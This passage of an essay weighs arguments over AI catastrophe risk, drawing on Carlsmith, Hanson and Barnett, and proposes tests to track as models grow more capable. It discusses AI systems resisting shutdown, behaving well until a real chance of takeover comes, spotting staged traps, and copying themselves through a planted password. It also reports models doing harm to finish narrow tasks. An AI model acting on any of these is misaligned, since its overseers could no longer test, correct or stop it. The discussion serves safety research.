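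*The Evolution Argument Sucks* treats the relevant gene as a unit of heredity rather than a molecule. On that view, traits stored on a computer might still count as genes. But this would preserve genetic fitness only if parents chose to pass on their own traits, and by then they might be free to choose any other traits instead.

Parents can't yet choose to have children without DNA who could live for a thousand years, and present behavior is only a rough guide to what they would do if they could. Most women who use donor eggs do so because their own are unlikely to work. They evidently prefer a child who doesn't carry their genes to no child, but many would have preferred one who does. So genes seem to matter to people, though less than having a child. An AI system's ordinary conduct is similarly weak evidence of what it would do with options it has never had.

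Motives may still be a useful guide where past behavior is not. Soares allows that an observer might have had an inkling of the human sweet tooth, and Simplicia, the optimist in the dialogue, thinks aliens could also have predicted the interest in sex and fun. Falk Lieder, commenting on a repost of an essay by Hanson, argues that such interests are predictable because a brain's detectors for useful things check only a few features, so new objects with those features will set them off. Erich Grunewald replies that this works for sucralose but not for poetry, chess or monasticism, so it would miss many failures.

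### Strange motives and safe actions

Doomimir supposes that a survivable future might depend on getting 100 bits of an AI's goals right, which a random guess would do about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Simplicia doubts that the target is that narrow, because a good reconstruction of a lost Shakespeare play could be valuable without being exact.

Carlsmith, writing in November 2025 shortly before he joined Anthropic, thinks that whether imperfect goals become more dangerous as capability grows depends on the kind of goal. He accepts that if a system optimizes extremely hard for a long-term outcome, even a slightly wrong goal probably leads to a nearly worthless world. (Yudkowsky has said that he expects current methods to produce goals that are much further off than that.) But Carlsmith thinks developers should build systems that follow instructions and reject certain actions, such as lying or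 resisting shutdown. In his view, such a system's motives can be quite alien as long as it rejects the dangerous actions it actually has a chance to take.

Carlsmith gives the example of "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. An AI that cares about schmonesty might still refuse every dangerous lie it has the opportunity to tell. He compares this to a program that recognizes cats differently from humans. The program may correctly classify nearly all new photographs, even if the image it scores as most catlike looks nothing like a cat. He thinks rejecting bad actions is more like classifying photographs than like searching for that image. If a system misjudges an action, the result may be odd behavior rather than an attempt to seize power.

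In the tutoring example, a rule against cheating would exclude both the leak and the fake accounts, however many ratings they would bring. But the system may find a harmful plan that the rule doesn't cover, which Carlsmith regards as one of the biggest problems for his approach. Suppose the rule has an independent 99 percent chance of covering each harmful plan. The chance that it covers them all is about 90 percent with 10 plans, but less than 1 percent with 500. Carlsmith therefore also wants developers to restrict what systems can do. He criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for assuming that taking over would be so easy for an AI that even a slight wish for power would be enough to motivate it.

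One of Carlsmith's readers objects that a system working toward a goal would probably treat an order to stop as an obstacle, so its planning would work against its restraint. This is a serious problem for systems that developers train to persist through long tasks, and some recent models have already been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Carlsmith calls it extremely scary to depend on alien motives in superintelligent systems, and he wants to use earlier AI systems to help find an alternative.

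He also thinks examples like condoms show that an AI's favorite world may differ from ours, not that it would break rules to bring that world about. But the Catholic Church forbids contraception, and most American Catholic women have used it anyway. A strong desire can override a learned rule once a convenient option exists, so developers would have to make the motive behind the rule strong as well as roughly accurate.

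### Changed descendants

Hanson objected in September 2025 that Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning also applies to human descendants, who will be changed by culture and natural selection and will eventually be far more powerful than anyone alive now. If nobody can predict what a mind will want after selection or training has changed it, and most of the things it could want would lead it to kill weaker beings, then people should fear their own descendants too. Hanson doubts that people should therefore try to prevent any changed descendants from existing.

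Some people reply that AI will change faster. Hanson answers that culture also changes values quickly, and he doesn't see why elapsed time should matter more than how much happens to the creatures involved. Another reader compares values to an engine. Random changes to its blueprint would almost certainly ruin it, but a skilled engineer's changes might not. On this view, human values can survive if people who hold them deliberately create others who share them.

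The engine comparison explains why someone might trust their grandchildren and not an arbitrary AI. It is less convincing over thousands of years, because nobody alive today can supervise the values of people in the year 5000. Carlsmith points out that the usual arguments for the fragility of value also apply to small differences between living people, and even to one person at different ages. He thinks this could be a reason to doubt the arguments or to worry more about humans, but AIs differ from humans much more than humans differ from one another. In an earlier essay, he found parts of Hanson's critique of the AI risk debate implausible but thought it pointed to "a real discomfort".

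Hanson's objection is strongest against the claim that any difference in values is fatal. People with different values often live together peacefully, but usually when each can resist the others. Rulers with almost unchecked power have often done terrible things with entirely human motives. So Hanson's comparison does little to show that a single AI system with such power would be safe.

### Whether there is only one try

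In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into the time before and after AI becomes powerful enough to kill everyone. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, but the ideas must work on the first try in the second. Like Kraus, Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp division. They compare future AI systems to Microsoft, which nobody can easily switch off but which couldn't take over the world either. If systems had this intermediate amount of power, developers would have time to notice and correct problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

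Yudkowsky and Soares reply to a similar objection with a story about people who try to enslave young dragons. The dragons in the story will roast their owners once they mature, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so the story isn't evidence about whether slow growth would help.

Slow growth helps only if faults show up while developers can still correct them. If a fault has a 30 percent chance of showing at each of ten stages, it has only a 2.8 percent chance of staying hidden through all ten. But a fault that appears only when a system really could take over would stay hidden through a hundred earlier stages. Developers can stage a fake opportunity to take over, but a clever enough system might recognize it as fake and behave well until a real one came along. The improvements from GPT-1 to GPT-5 mostly concerned faults that people could see and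 survive, so they are better evidence about faults that show up early than about faults that appear only when a system could take over.

There must be a first time when a system could succeed in taking over, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, but that situation needn't be very different from earlier ones. Carlsmith suggests that developers could increase a system's capability only where it has no chance to go rogue, then test it at its new level before giving it important work. They could also keep checking a random sample of its real tasks, so that it can't predict which ones. This works only if developers can judge the system's work and control its opportunities to go rogue, and both become harder as it gets smarter.

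Hanson similarly suggests that people might continue rewarding and reacting to AI behavior for a long time. Marklund and colleagues think a system might avoid the catastrophe in their proof if it kept learning what people want and asked about outcomes it was unsure of, but they leave this question to future research.

### What to measure as systems improve

A direct test would have a system use its trained score to choose the best of 10, 1,000 and 100,000 plans, while independent judges rate each choice. In 2022 OpenAI researchers ran a similar test on language models, with a separate scoring model in place of human judges. As they optimized harder for the trained score, the separate model's ratings first rose and then fell. A larger language model didn't overoptimize any more than a smaller one. That is mildly encouraging, but the researchers compared only two sizes, both tiny by current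 standards.

Repeating this test with each new generation of models, and keeping a record of the failures, would help show which side is right.

| What to measure | Result that favors the pessimists | Result that favors gradual correction |
|---|---|---|
| Judged quality as the system compares more plans | It starts to fall sooner in more capable systems | It keeps rising, or starts to fall later |
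| Behavior after a system gets a new tool | Serious misuse that developers didn't predict | Developers predict most misuse in advance |
| Rules against particular actions | More capable systems find more ways around them | The same rules keep working in more capable systems |
| Faults that developers have repaired | They return in new forms at the next level of capability | The repairs carry over |

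Developers could also plant fake opportunities that a system would believe are real, such as an unguarded password that would let it copy itself. If a system would use one such password in a thousand, the chance that it would ignore 10,000 of them is about 1 in 22,000. Ignoring them all would be strong evidence that it rarely uses such passwords, provided it didn't recognize the trap. It would be much weaker evidence about how the system would act on kinds of opportunities the developers hadn't thought to plant.
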